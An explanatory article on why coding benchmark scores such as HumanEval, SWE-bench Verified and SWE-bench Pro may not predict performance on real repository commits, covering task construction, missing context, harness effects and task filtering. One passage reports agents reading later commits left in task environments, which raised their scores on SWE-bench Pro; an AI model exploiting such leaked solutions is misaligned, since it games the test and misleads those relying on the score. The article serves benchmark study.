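# Why coding benchmark scores may not predict performance on real repository commits

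## What coding benchmarks measure and what a commit requires

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks. A language model writes code for each task, and a program runs that code against tests. The score is usually the percentage of tasks for which the code passes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and readers often take them as a forecast of how well the model will work on real software.

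Developers keep software in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. Each entry in the history is a commit, a recorded change to the files with its author, date and message. On most shared projects, a developer first submits a change as a pull request, a proposed set of commits. A maintainer reviews the pull request and has the authority to merge it into the project or reject it. How well a benchmark score predicts whether a change will be merged depends partly on what the benchmark's tests check.

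### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to measure Codex, a model OpenAI had trained on public code. HumanEval has 164 Python problems. Each gives the model a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a short description, often with an example or two, and the model writes the body. Unit tests decide the result. Each test is a small piece of code that calls the function with chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer, and a problem has 7.7 tests on average.

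The problems are small. One is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, which takes a single line, and Codex got it right in about 90% of attempts. Another is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, which Codex got right in only 17% of attempts. Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had trained on public repositories, which already contained solutions to many published puzzles.

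HumanEval marks a model's code by running tests rather than comparing it with a reference solution, because a text comparison would penalise correct code that is written differently. Chen and colleagues also argued that developers judge code this way, since integrating new code usually depends on "creating and passing unit tests". Much of the case for using benchmark scores to predict performance on real commits rests on that observation. However, HumanEval only checks whether the model's code passes tests and doesn't require the model to write any.

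A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so the number of attempts matters. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n attempts per problem (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. Take a problem with n = 10 attempts of which c = 3 pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, and pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 it is C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 21/252, or 1/12, and pass@5 is about 0.92. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased.

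The choice of k in pass@k has a large effect on the score. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. But achieving the second figure in practice requires picking out a correct attempt, and the only sure way to do that is to have the tests in advance. A developer fixing a new bug doesn't have them, so pass@1 is more relevant to real work, and the repository benchmarks mostly report it.

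### How a SWE-bench task works

HumanEval functions stand alone, whereas most real changes alter code that already exists. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from such changes. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

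OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a small example from Django, a framework for building websites. In the reported issue, Django accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The fix changed the end of a text pattern in two places in one file. Benchmark builders split the merged change in two to make a task. The edits to ordinary code become the reference patch (called the "gold patch" in many papers), which is the human solution used to build and check the task. The edits to test files become the hidden tests.

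The model gets the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood just before the fix. It sees neither the reference patch nor the hidden tests. It has to produce a patch of its own, that is, a set of line edits. The marking program then goes through these steps:

1. It resets the repository to the commit before the fix and installs the project.
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch is malformed, the program attempts a repair, and if that fails too the task scores zero.
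4. It runs the test files that the original pull request had touched.
5. It compares the results with two lists of tests drawn up in advance.

The first list holds the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch fixes the bug. For the Django task, such a test would submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The second list holds the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the fix. They check for regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. For the Django task, they would check that Django still accepts ordinary usernames.

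A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test that doesn't run counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and its reference patch edits about 15 lines in a single function. A model's patch can be completely different from the human one as long as the tests pass.

In the first SWE-bench trials, each model received the issue and some files selected by a keyword search, and it answered in a single response. Models now work on these tasks as agents, reading files, running commands and editing code step by step. The software that gives a model its tools, context and instructions is called the harness. It affects the result, so a SWE-bench score measures the model and the harness together.

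### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, was the standard coding score in model announcements for about two years. The task format did not change. The reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025).

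*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the original SWE-bench. Its 1,865 tasks come from pairs of consecutive commits in 41 repositories, with the older commit as the starting point and the newer one as the source of the reference patch and tests. It leaves out trivial edits, and its average reference patch is 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines and 1.7 files in SWE-bench. Only 731 tasks are public. Another 858 are kept private for a later check, and 276 come from the private code of startup companies.

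Commit messages often contain too little detail to work from, so people wrote the task descriptions for Pro. Each includes a problem statement, a list of requirements, and any function and class names that the tests expect. This makes the marking fairer but removes part of the job. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether a model can carry out a change after receiving significant detail, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. Although Pro tasks are closer to industrial work in size, their detailed descriptions make them less like it in how much the request spells out.

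The SWE-bench site also lists a 300-task set that is cheaper to run, a set covering nine programming languages, and one whose issues contain images. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) adds FEA-Bench, which covers new features. Most of the argument about whether scores predict performance on real commits concerns Verified and Pro.

### From a request to a merged commit

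A developer handling the Django username report first has to understand the request, including whether the fix should cover other invisible characters and what happens to people who already have such a username. A short report may not settle these questions, and Deng and colleagues note that solving an issue typically takes a lot of communication among users, contributors and maintainers. The developer then has to find the right place in a project of several thousand files, which can take longer than the edit. After the edit, the developer writes a test that would have caught the fault.

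On a well-run project, the pull request then triggers automated checks, which usually include style checks and the full test suite, often run on several versions of the language. A maintainer reads the change and may ask for another approach, a clearer name or a line of documentation. Once the maintainer merges the change, later developers will read the new code, build on it and repair it.

The table sets these steps against what each benchmark scores.

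| Step | HumanEval | SWE-bench and Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Slightly: the description is short and nearly complete | In part: the model works from the issue text and cannot ask anyone | In part: written requirements settle most doubts |
| Finding the code | No | Indirectly: a patch in the wrong place fails | Indirectly, usually across several files |
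| Editing | Yes, one function | Yes | Yes, with larger edits |
| Writing tests | No | No | No |
| Passing automated checks | A few unit tests | Tests in the files that the human change touched | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests that people have reviewed |
| Review by a maintainer | No | No | No |
| Later upkeep | No | No | No |

An agent on SWE-bench may write its own tests as it works, but they don't affect its score. Neither does anything else that a reviewer would notice but the benchmark's tests wouldn't detect. More generally, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) points out that a program can pass every test and still be hard to read, slow or open to attack.

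Benchmarks leave out some of these steps for practical reasons. Tests run in minutes and should give the same result every time, while maintainers have little time and disagree with each other. A benchmark that thousands of people can run needs grading that is quick and inexpensive. Despite the empty rows at the bottom of the table, the scores could still be a good stand-in for the untested steps if models that pass tests also tend to write code that maintainers accept and can work with later. Researchers have to measure whether they do.

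### The scores so far

When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI reported that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. By September 1, 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard was 97.00%, achieved by Claude Opus 5. Vals AI, which runs the benchmark tests itself, has since stopped testing new models on Verified because the scores have saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to leave much room for improvement. Scores on HumanEval saturated earlier.

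SWE-bench Pro was meant to leave more room for scores to improve, and at first it did. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement, GPT-5 led with 23.3% on the public tasks, while most top models scored above 70% on Verified. Eight months later the best score on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

AI companies have begun to move away from SWE-bench. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and contamination (the exposure of a model to benchmark tasks or their solutions during training). It later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The launch table for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, has no SWE-bench scores. It lists coding scores of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, two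 newer benchmarks.

### Three things a score might predict

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test, for example, can be fair and accurately marked but still be a poor measure of how well someone writes. HumanEval is a reasonable measure of writing short Python functions from a description, but presenting the same score as a measure of software engineering requires further evidence. In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM, Google software engineer Satish Chandra lists five questions to ask of any benchmark. The first is whether it represents the full complexity and diversity of the work people want AI to help with. Chandra thinks most benchmarks fail at least one of the five, and points out that there are no commonly adopted benchmarks for reviewing, debugging or transforming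 code.

"Predict" is also imprecise here. A manager deciding how much work to hand to an agent wants to know what share of real tasks it will complete. A buyer choosing between two models needs only their ranking. A forecaster wants to know how fast models are getting better at real work. A benchmark can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another. If its tasks are too easy, for example, it will overstate the share of real tasks that every model can complete, but it may still rank the models correctly.

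Comparing Verified with FrontierCode, which the AI coding company Cognition released in 2026 for more capable models, shows something similar. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives scores on the benchmark's hardest set, Diamond, for four models that Vals AI also ran on Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | FrontierCode Diamond (Cognition) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 13.4% |
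| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 4.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.2% | 3.8% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the levels are almost unrelated. Neither column is the share of real tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 would complete in somebody's repository, which depends on which tasks one counts and what one accepts as completion. Brand and Denain make a fairly narrow case for Verified. They argue that a saturated score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories by themselves. That evidence would be useful, but it would fall well short of a completion rate for software work in general.

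Four models are too few to establish that rankings carry over, and these four already had scores some way apart. Rankings mean less when scores are close to the maximum. The top three models on Vals AI's list scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so three tasks out of 500 separate first place from second, and one task separates second from third. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a standard error of about 0.8 points on a score of 97%, which is larger than the gap between first and second. Changing the harness can affect a model's score by more than that. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal harness that Vals AI uses for its comparisons and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, a difference of about six points, which is larger than the gap between first and ninth place.

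The rate of progress is even harder to read from the scores. The best score on Verified rose by 6 points in the six months to February 2026, while the best score on the public part of Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, over a largely overlapping period. The gains differ because scores on Verified had little room left to rise and scores on Pro had a lot. Part of the rise on Pro may not come from better models at all. A later version of the paper by Deng and colleagues gives GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 41.8% on the same 731 tasks for which the launch figure was 23.3%. From 41.8%, the rise to 80.3% is about 39 points. Scores on Verified have also jumped without a change of model. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps its own record of scores in *SWE-bench Verified*, upgraded its harness and raised its token limits (caps on how much text a model may process) in February 2026.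 Scores rose significantly when it ran key models again, and its default chart now leaves out the earlier results.

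## From single functions to code inside a repository

A HumanEval problem contains everything a model needs to solve it. Code in a real project usually calls functions and classes that exist only in that project. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a count across 500 repositories in which only 27% of functions were self-contained, meaning that they used nothing beyond standard or public libraries. For the other 73%, a model that is good at Python can still write code that fails, because it lacks information about the names used in the project and how the project's parts behave.

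### A function that works alone and fails in a project

Suppose the task is to add up the price of an online order. A model that sees only this request might write:

```python
def order_total(order):
    return sum(item.price * item.quantity for item in order.items)
```

This is correct for any order that has a list called `items`, and it would pass a test in the style of HumanEval. In the shop's own code, though, orders look like this:

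```python
class OrderLine:
    def __init__(self, unit_price, quantity, cancelled=False):
        self.unit_price = unit_price    # a Money object
        self.quantity = quantity
        self.cancelled = cancelled

class Order:
    def __init__(self, lines):
        self.lines = lines              # a list of OrderLine objects
```

An `Order` here has `lines` but no `items`, so the function stops with an AttributeError, which Python raises when code uses an attribute (a named piece of data or a method) that an object doesn't have. Changing the names to `lines` and `unit_price` leads to a second failure if this project's `Money` class doesn't allow adding money to an ordinary number, because the number has no currency. Python's `sum` starts from the number 0, so the function now stops with a TypeError, the error for an operation on the wrong kind of value.

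Once that is fixed, the code runs but returns too high a total for some orders, because the shop keeps cancelled lines in the list and only marks them as cancelled. A test that checks the total then fails with an AssertionError. None of this was in the original request, but a developer would find it by opening the file that defines `Order` and seeing how nearby functions treat cancelled lines.

### Classes from real projects

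Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, found many errors like these. They asked seven models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Codestral and Qwen 2.5 Coder) to write whole Python classes. One hundred of the classes came from ClassEval, a benchmark of handwritten tasks, and another 400 came from open-source projects on GitHub. Each model received a skeleton of the class, with its method names, their inputs and the developers' descriptions of them (docstrings), and had to fill in all the methods in a single response.

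The models scored 84–89% on the handwritten classes and 25–34% on the real ones. These figures are the average share of tests passed per class, so a class that passes half its tests scores 50%. Scores are lower under the stricter rule that a class must pass every test. *RealisticCodeBench* (Yu, Chen and colleagues) cites a ClassEval score of 37.0% for GPT-4 under that rule, although GPT-4 is also older than the seven models in the class-level study.

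Across all the experiments, AttributeError made up 44% of the failures and TypeError another 22%. The mix of errors was very different for handwritten and real classes.

| Share of failures | Handwritten classes | Real classes, older projects | Real classes, newer projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributeError | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| TypeError | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| AssertionError | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |

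Failing code for handwritten classes usually ran but gave a wrong answer, while failing code for real classes usually crashed before a test could check its answer. None of the failures were syntax errors.

Comparing the older and newer projects in the table also tested whether the models benefited from having seen the code in training. Half of the real classes came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code used to train many models. The other half came from repositories created after March 31, 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. Six of the seven models did about equally well on both halves, and the difference for the seventh, GPT-OSS, was negligible in size. Familiarity with the older code therefore seems to have helped very little. This is only a rough check, however, because CodeSearchNet stores separate functions, so a model trained on it may never have seen the complete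 classes.

The study's main limitation is that the models received no repository context. They had to write code without the project's other classes, which is like writing `order_total` without seeing `Order`. Rahman and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the gap and describe their results as a lower bound.

The tests, which a program called Pynguin generated from the original classes, may have made the problem worse. A skeleton leaves out the method bodies, where Python classes usually create their attributes, so a test could look for an attribute whose name the model couldn't have known. Rahman and colleagues checked whether dependence on other classes explained the gap, and found the gap only slightly smaller among the classes with the fewest such links. But the models also received those classes as skeletons, so this check can't separate the effect of hard code from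 that of missing information.

### Functions and whole repositories

REPOCOD, a benchmark by Liang and colleagues, gives models some of the project. It has 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects. For each task, the researchers delete the body of one function, ask a model to rewrite it from the developers' description, and run the developers' own tests, 314 per function on average. About half of the functions use code from other files.

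The projects average 2,610 files, far more than a model of that time could process at once, so Liang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to show the model. They tested ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V2.5, and six smaller open models from the CodeLlama, DeepSeekCoder and OpenCodeInterpreter families. GPT-4o did best, scoring about 27%, while the best models of the time scored about 90% on HumanEval.

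| What GPT-4o received besides the description | Self-contained functions | Functions that use the same file | Functions that use other files | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| The rest of the file | 39.3% | 35.0% | 16.3% | 26.8% |
| Related functions, found by keyword | 39.3% | 31.1% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Related functions, found by similarity of meaning | 44.6% | 36.7% | 12.9% | 27.0% |
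| The functions that the reference solution calls | 35.1% | 31.1% | 12.2% | 22.8% |

Context more than doubled the score. It even helped with self-contained functions, which call nothing else in the project, perhaps because nearby code shows how the developers name things and handle bad input. Surprisingly, as the last row shows, giving GPT-4o exactly the functions it needed to call worked less well than giving it the rest of the file. A neighbouring function that already skips cancelled lines may be more useful than knowing that `Order` has `lines`. When Liang and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's failures, they mostly found missing checks on inputs and mistakes in the core logic. GPT-4o also did poorly on long functions, passing fewer than 10% of those over 232 tokens (words or pieces of words).

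*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a larger task, writing an entire repository. Its 61 Python projects all date from after December 2024. The model gets written requirements and a design listing the packages, the classes and their methods, much as a developer might at a company that designs software before coding it. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The best average for any model was 91% of the required parts written, 45% of them able to run, and 19% of tests passed.

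Missing context explains less here, since the design names every class and method and there is no older code to discover. The models had trouble writing many parts that worked together. Larger repositories were generally harder, though not consistently. When the models wrote each repository in one go, the average share of tests passed was 25% for projects under 500 lines, 7% for 500 to 1,000 lines, 16% for 1,000 to 2,000 lines and 6% for those over 2,000 lines. With only 10 to 20 projects in each group, the order of the middle two may be due to chance. The models also could not run their code, and a single faulty import can stop a whole file from loading.

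### Old functions and newer repositories

When a benchmark gives a model the repository, the score can depend on which version the model gets. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, point out that earlier benchmarks used the latest version, even for functions that were years old. This can make the score too high or too low. Suppose a developer wrote `order_total` in 2019, and a colleague copied most of it into a new function, `refund_total`, in 2022. A model that has to write `order_total` with today's repository can copy the answer from `refund_total`, which didn't exist in 2019. But if the developer relied on a helper function that someone has since deleted, the model lacks code it should have had.

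To measure the effect, Zheng and colleagues built HumanEvo, a set of 400 functions from open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. They gave seven models each task twice, once with the latest version of the repository and once with the version from just before developers added the function. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, three sizes of CodeLlama and two of DeepSeekCoder. With the older version, GPT-4's score fell from 34.5% to 26.5% in Python and from 20.5% to 14.5% in Java.

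Zheng and colleagues report that using the latest version inflated scores by 10.0% to 61.1% across all the models and ways of choosing context. These percentages are the drop divided by the higher score, so GPT-4's loss of 8 points in Python counts as 23%. The 61.1% comes from the smaller DeepSeekCoder model in Java, whose score fell from 18.0% to 7.0%. Dividing by the realistic score instead would give a much larger figure, since 18.0% is more than two and a half times 7.0%.

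Leaked code had a bigger effect than missing code. In Python, GPT-4 solved 15 tasks only with the latest repository and none only with the older one. In Java, it solved 16 only with the latest repository and 4 only with the older one. Scores fell by about 31% on average for functions that used code outside their own class, compared with 14% for functions that didn't. REPOCOD probably has the same flaw, because Liang and colleagues used the October 2024 version of each project regardless of when the function was written. Its scores with context may therefore be somewhat too high.

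SWE-bench avoids this problem in the files themselves by resetting the repository to the commit before the fix. But the stored history can still contain later commits, and an agent that can run commands can read them. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found such commits in some of the task environments they took from existing benchmarks, and deleted them before testing any agent. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found the same leak in the public environments for SWE-bench Pro, where it raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%.

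Removing later commits prevents this. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design for two projects, DragonFly and React. It freezes each repository at a fixed date and draws tasks only from pull requests that maintainers merged afterwards. The task is only to predict which files each pull request changed, but the same rule would work for code-writing tasks.

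### What agents have changed

The models tested in the class-level study, REPOCOD, RealBench and HumanEvo couldn't open files themselves, run their code or correct a mistake after seeing an error message. Most are also old by now. The newest, GPT-5 from August 2025, appears only in the class-level study. The newest model in RealBench is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. GPT-4o, the strongest model on REPOCOD, dates from May 2024, and HumanEvo's models are older still. Several of the open models are small, with around 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

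An agent working on the shop example would run `order_total`, see that `Order` has no `items`, open the file and correct the name. It could fix the TypeError the same way. The cancelled lines are harder because the program gives a wrong total without an error message. The agent has to notice the convention in other code or run a test that covers it.

Access to the repository didn't close the gap at first. *SWE-agent* presented an early agent that could look up whatever it needed in a repository. In 2024, the agent repaired 87.7% of the short, broken functions in the HumanEvalFix benchmark but resolved only 12.5% of the repository tasks in SWE-bench.

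Results are now far higher, with scores of up to 97% on SWE-bench Verified. *Claw-SWE-Bench* reports results on 350 real issues from 43 repositories in eight languages, with later commits removed and internet access blocked. GLM 5.1 resolved between 63% and 73% of them, depending on the harness. Qwen 3.6-flash, which was cheaper to run, resolved between 38.5% and 62.8%, so changing the harness could change its score by 24 points.

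These figures don't show what an agent would score on REPOCOD or RealBench, because fixing an issue usually means a small edit to working code, while those benchmarks require writing whole functions or projects. The figures do make some older advice doubtful. Rahman and colleagues tell organisations to expect pass rates of 25–34% when a model writes real classes. That range is reasonable for a model without access to the project, but a poor guide to an agent that can read the project and run the tests.

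### Missing context, difficulty and different skills

GPT-4o's results on REPOCOD give a rough estimate, for one model, of how much missing context lowers scores. GPT-4o scored 11% when given only the description, roughly 80 points below the best models on HumanEval, and about 16 points higher when also given selected context. This gain understates the role of context because the selection was often poor. In 492 of the 675 tasks that needed other code from the project, the keyword search found none of the required functions. GPT-4o passed 20% of those 492 tasks, compared with 41% of the 73 tasks for which the search found more than half of the required functions. Some of that difference may arise because functions with few dependencies are easier to write and easier to find context for.

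The self-contained functions give a better idea of difficulty because they don't need to call anything else in the project. GPT-4o passed at most 45% of them, about half its level on HumanEval. These functions are longer than HumanEval's and face many more tests, and adding tests to HumanEval lowers scores there too. So for GPT-4o, roughly 45 points of the gap would probably have remained even if the model had seen every dependency.

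The class-level gap looks more like a matter of context. Rahman and colleagues compare their results with RepoClassBench, another benchmark of real classes, where models started from a similar 24–34% in Python and gained 40 to 54 points with tools that let them search the repository and revise their code. A gain that large would close most of the gap between scores on handwritten and real classes. However, the two benchmarks use different tests, and it isn't clear how much of the gain came from finding information and how much from fixing mistakes.

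It is harder to measure how far repository work requires a different skill. The error table suggests that it does, since handwritten classes mostly tested logic and real ones mostly tested whether the code fitted its surroundings. Yu and colleagues provide evidence from 417 problems that do not depend on any one repository, so missing context is unlikely to matter. They built the problems from code that developers had labelled as written by ChatGPT or Copilot. CodeGeeX4-9B scored 82.3% on HumanEval but 55.5% on the Python version of these problems, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fell from 78.6% to 47.7%. Both models are small, and Yu and colleagues suspect that some models have specialised in HumanEval's style of problem.

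Strong models with similar HumanEval scores can differ more on code inside a repository. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same kind of context on REPOCOD, and GPT-4o passed 27.0% of the tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 17.5%. Leading models at the time all scored close to 90% on HumanEval.

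## Which kinds of software work become benchmark tasks

SWE-bench tasks come from real changes to software projects, but most such changes could never become tasks. About one in 40 of the pull requests that Jimenez and colleagues collected made it into the benchmark, and about one in 190 into SWE-bench Verified. The filters that removed the rest exist mainly so that a program can mark the answers, but they also determine which kinds of work a score covers.

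### From 93,139 pull requests to 500 tasks

The table shows how many pull requests or tasks remained after each stage, and how many of those came from Django. The first three rows use counts from Jimenez and colleagues. The Django share of Verified comes from *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | Number left | Share from Django |
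|---|---|---|
| All pull requests from 12 projects | 93,139 | 18% |
| Merged, linked to an issue, and with changes to test files | 11,407 | 25% |
| Tests run, and at least one goes from failing to passing | 2,294 | 37% |
| Passed human review and selected for Verified | 500 | 46% |

The conditions in the second row removed 88% of the pull requests. The merge condition excludes work that maintainers rejected or contributors abandoned. The issue condition excludes work that nobody described in an issue beforehand, such as tidying code, upgrading a library or fixing a bug that the developer happened to notice.

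The issue condition removes many ordinary bug fixes too. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 195,075 merged pull requests from 106 popular repositories, all marked as fixes by their titles or labels. Only 57,725 (30%) closed an issue with a description of at least 80 characters, so a benchmark that requires such an issue would exclude about 70% of these fixes before applying any other rule.

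The test condition excludes most changes to documentation, configuration and visual layout. It also tends to exclude refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour and so cannot make a test of that behaviour go from failing to passing. Pull requests that only add tests are also excluded, because they contain no non-test code to use as a reference patch. *daVinci-Env* (2026), a more recent system for collecting tasks, explicitly excludes them.

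The next stage removed 80% of the remaining candidates. Roughly half of the candidates failed because the old version of the project wouldn't install on a current machine or its tests wouldn't run. Jimenez and colleagues dropped candidates without a fail-to-pass test. They also dropped candidates whose tests call a function or class that the change introduced, since a model can't predict a name that the issue doesn't mention. This is fair, but it mostly removes new features. If a developer adds a function called `refund_total` to an online shop, its tests will almost certainly call `refund_total`.

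The share of pull requests that passed these stages varied widely between projects. Jimenez and colleagues collected about as many pull requests from the plotting library Matplotlib (16,545) as from Django (16,914), but Matplotlib yielded 184 tasks and Django 850.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that three people reviewed each task, and one serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks reviewed. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct answer, including some tasks with both problems.

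The review removed long tasks much more often than short ones. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 original tasks, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but Verified contains only 45, or 12%. By the same arithmetic, about 37% of the shorter tasks passed the review. Longer tasks probably leave more details unstated, which gives reviewers more to object to.

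GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified, using the best harness tested on each. Easier tasks don't fully explain the increase, because OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly among the shorter ones. This would be expected if the review had removed tasks that no model could pass.

Newer collections draw on far more projects, which reduces the dependence on Django, but they still leave out changes without an issue or a test. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) starts from 8,577 Python repositories with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), narrows them to 2,609, and runs SWE-bench's collection script on those. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) covers many languages and accepts projects with as few as 25 stars. It finds about 580,000 candidate tasks, each with a resolved issue and new or modified tests, in 21,000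 repositories.

### What the remaining tasks contain

Bug fixes make up 87% of SWE-bench Verified, feature requests 9% and refactorings 4%, according to an Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite. Five of the benchmark's 12 projects supply over 80% of the tasks. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so models often work on code written for versions of Python that developers have since stopped using.

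Because so much of Verified comes from Django, a high score could partly reflect knowledge of that project. Shibaev and colleagues tested whether skill at fixing Django's issues carries over to other work on Django. They had models write a method from its description, finish a half-written method, and repair a deliberately broken one. Models with extra training on SWE-bench-style issue fixing did little or no better on these tasks than the models they were built from. This suggests that the type of task matters as well as the project, but the models were fairly small, with up to 32 billion parameters, and worked without an agent harness, so the result may not apply to leading agents.

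SWE-bench and SWE-benchVerified contain only Python tasks. The evidence on how much this matters comes from other kinds of work, namely code review and merging. Yang and colleagues tested agents that review code in Python, Java, C#, Rust and JavaScript or TypeScript, and found no significant effect of language after adjusting for other differences. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) tested models on combining conflicting edits in 11 languages. Python, Java and PHP were among the easiest, while C was noticeably harder. A Python score may therefore be a reasonable guide to performance in other popular languages but overstate performance in C.

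### How large the changes are

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the average size of a reference solution across benchmarks. The comparison includes SWE-rebench and Multi-SWE-bench, which collect issue fixes much as SWE-bench does. It also includes FeatureBench, where each task is a whole feature; SWE-EVO, where a task combines all the changes between two releases; and ProgramBench, where the model builds a complete program. SWE-Milestone's own tasks are groups of related commits that an agent completes in sequence.

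| Benchmark | What one task covers | Average lines |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | One function | 6.8 |
| SWE-bench | One pull request | 32.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | One change | 107 |
| SWE-rebench | One pull request | 142 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | One pull request | 246 |
| SWE-Milestone | A group of related commits | 570 |
| SWE-EVO | Everything between two releases | 611 |
| FeatureBench | One feature | 790 |
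| ProgramBench | A whole program | Over 8,000 |

A few very large changes pull these averages up. SWE-bench's largest reference patch edits 5,888 lines, while the median is about 15. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified are smaller. Brand and Denain report an average of 5 changed lines for tasks rated under 15 minutes, 14 for tasks rated 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 for tasks rated one to four hours. The average across these groups is about 13 lines, excluding the three longest tasks. The SWE-bench Pro average is about eight times that.

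Ordinary commits vary more in size than the tasks in Verified. Deng and colleagues describe a typical project history as many trivial commits, such as typo fixes, and a few substantial ones. Some commits change only documentation or build settings. Verified leaves out most of the trivial edits, which a model would presumably get right, and most of the large changes, which it would more often get wrong. These omissions bias a forecast in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on whether one counts commits or the hours spent on them.

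Pull requests can also be much larger than the tasks in Verified. The 1,000 open-source pull requests that Yang and colleagues used had a median size of 189 changed lines. The median for pull requests in general is probably lower, because they chose ones in which somebody had found a bug, and larger changes have more room for bugs. Part of the gap also comes from what each study counted, since reference patches exclude edits to test files.

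### How people word a request

People write GitHub issues for strangers who may read them months later, so a good issue describes the failure, the steps to reproduce it, the software versions involved and the expected behavior. Someone using a coding agent is usually in the middle of the work and may type only "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), which gives that example, measured how the two kinds of text differ and how the difference affects scores.

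One study compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents, with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user only named the bug or feature, sometimes adding details such as a link or a date. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The real requests were usually casual in tone and the benchmark descriptions formal. The real requests were also shorter on average, at 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for the four benchmarks that Kim and colleagues checked.

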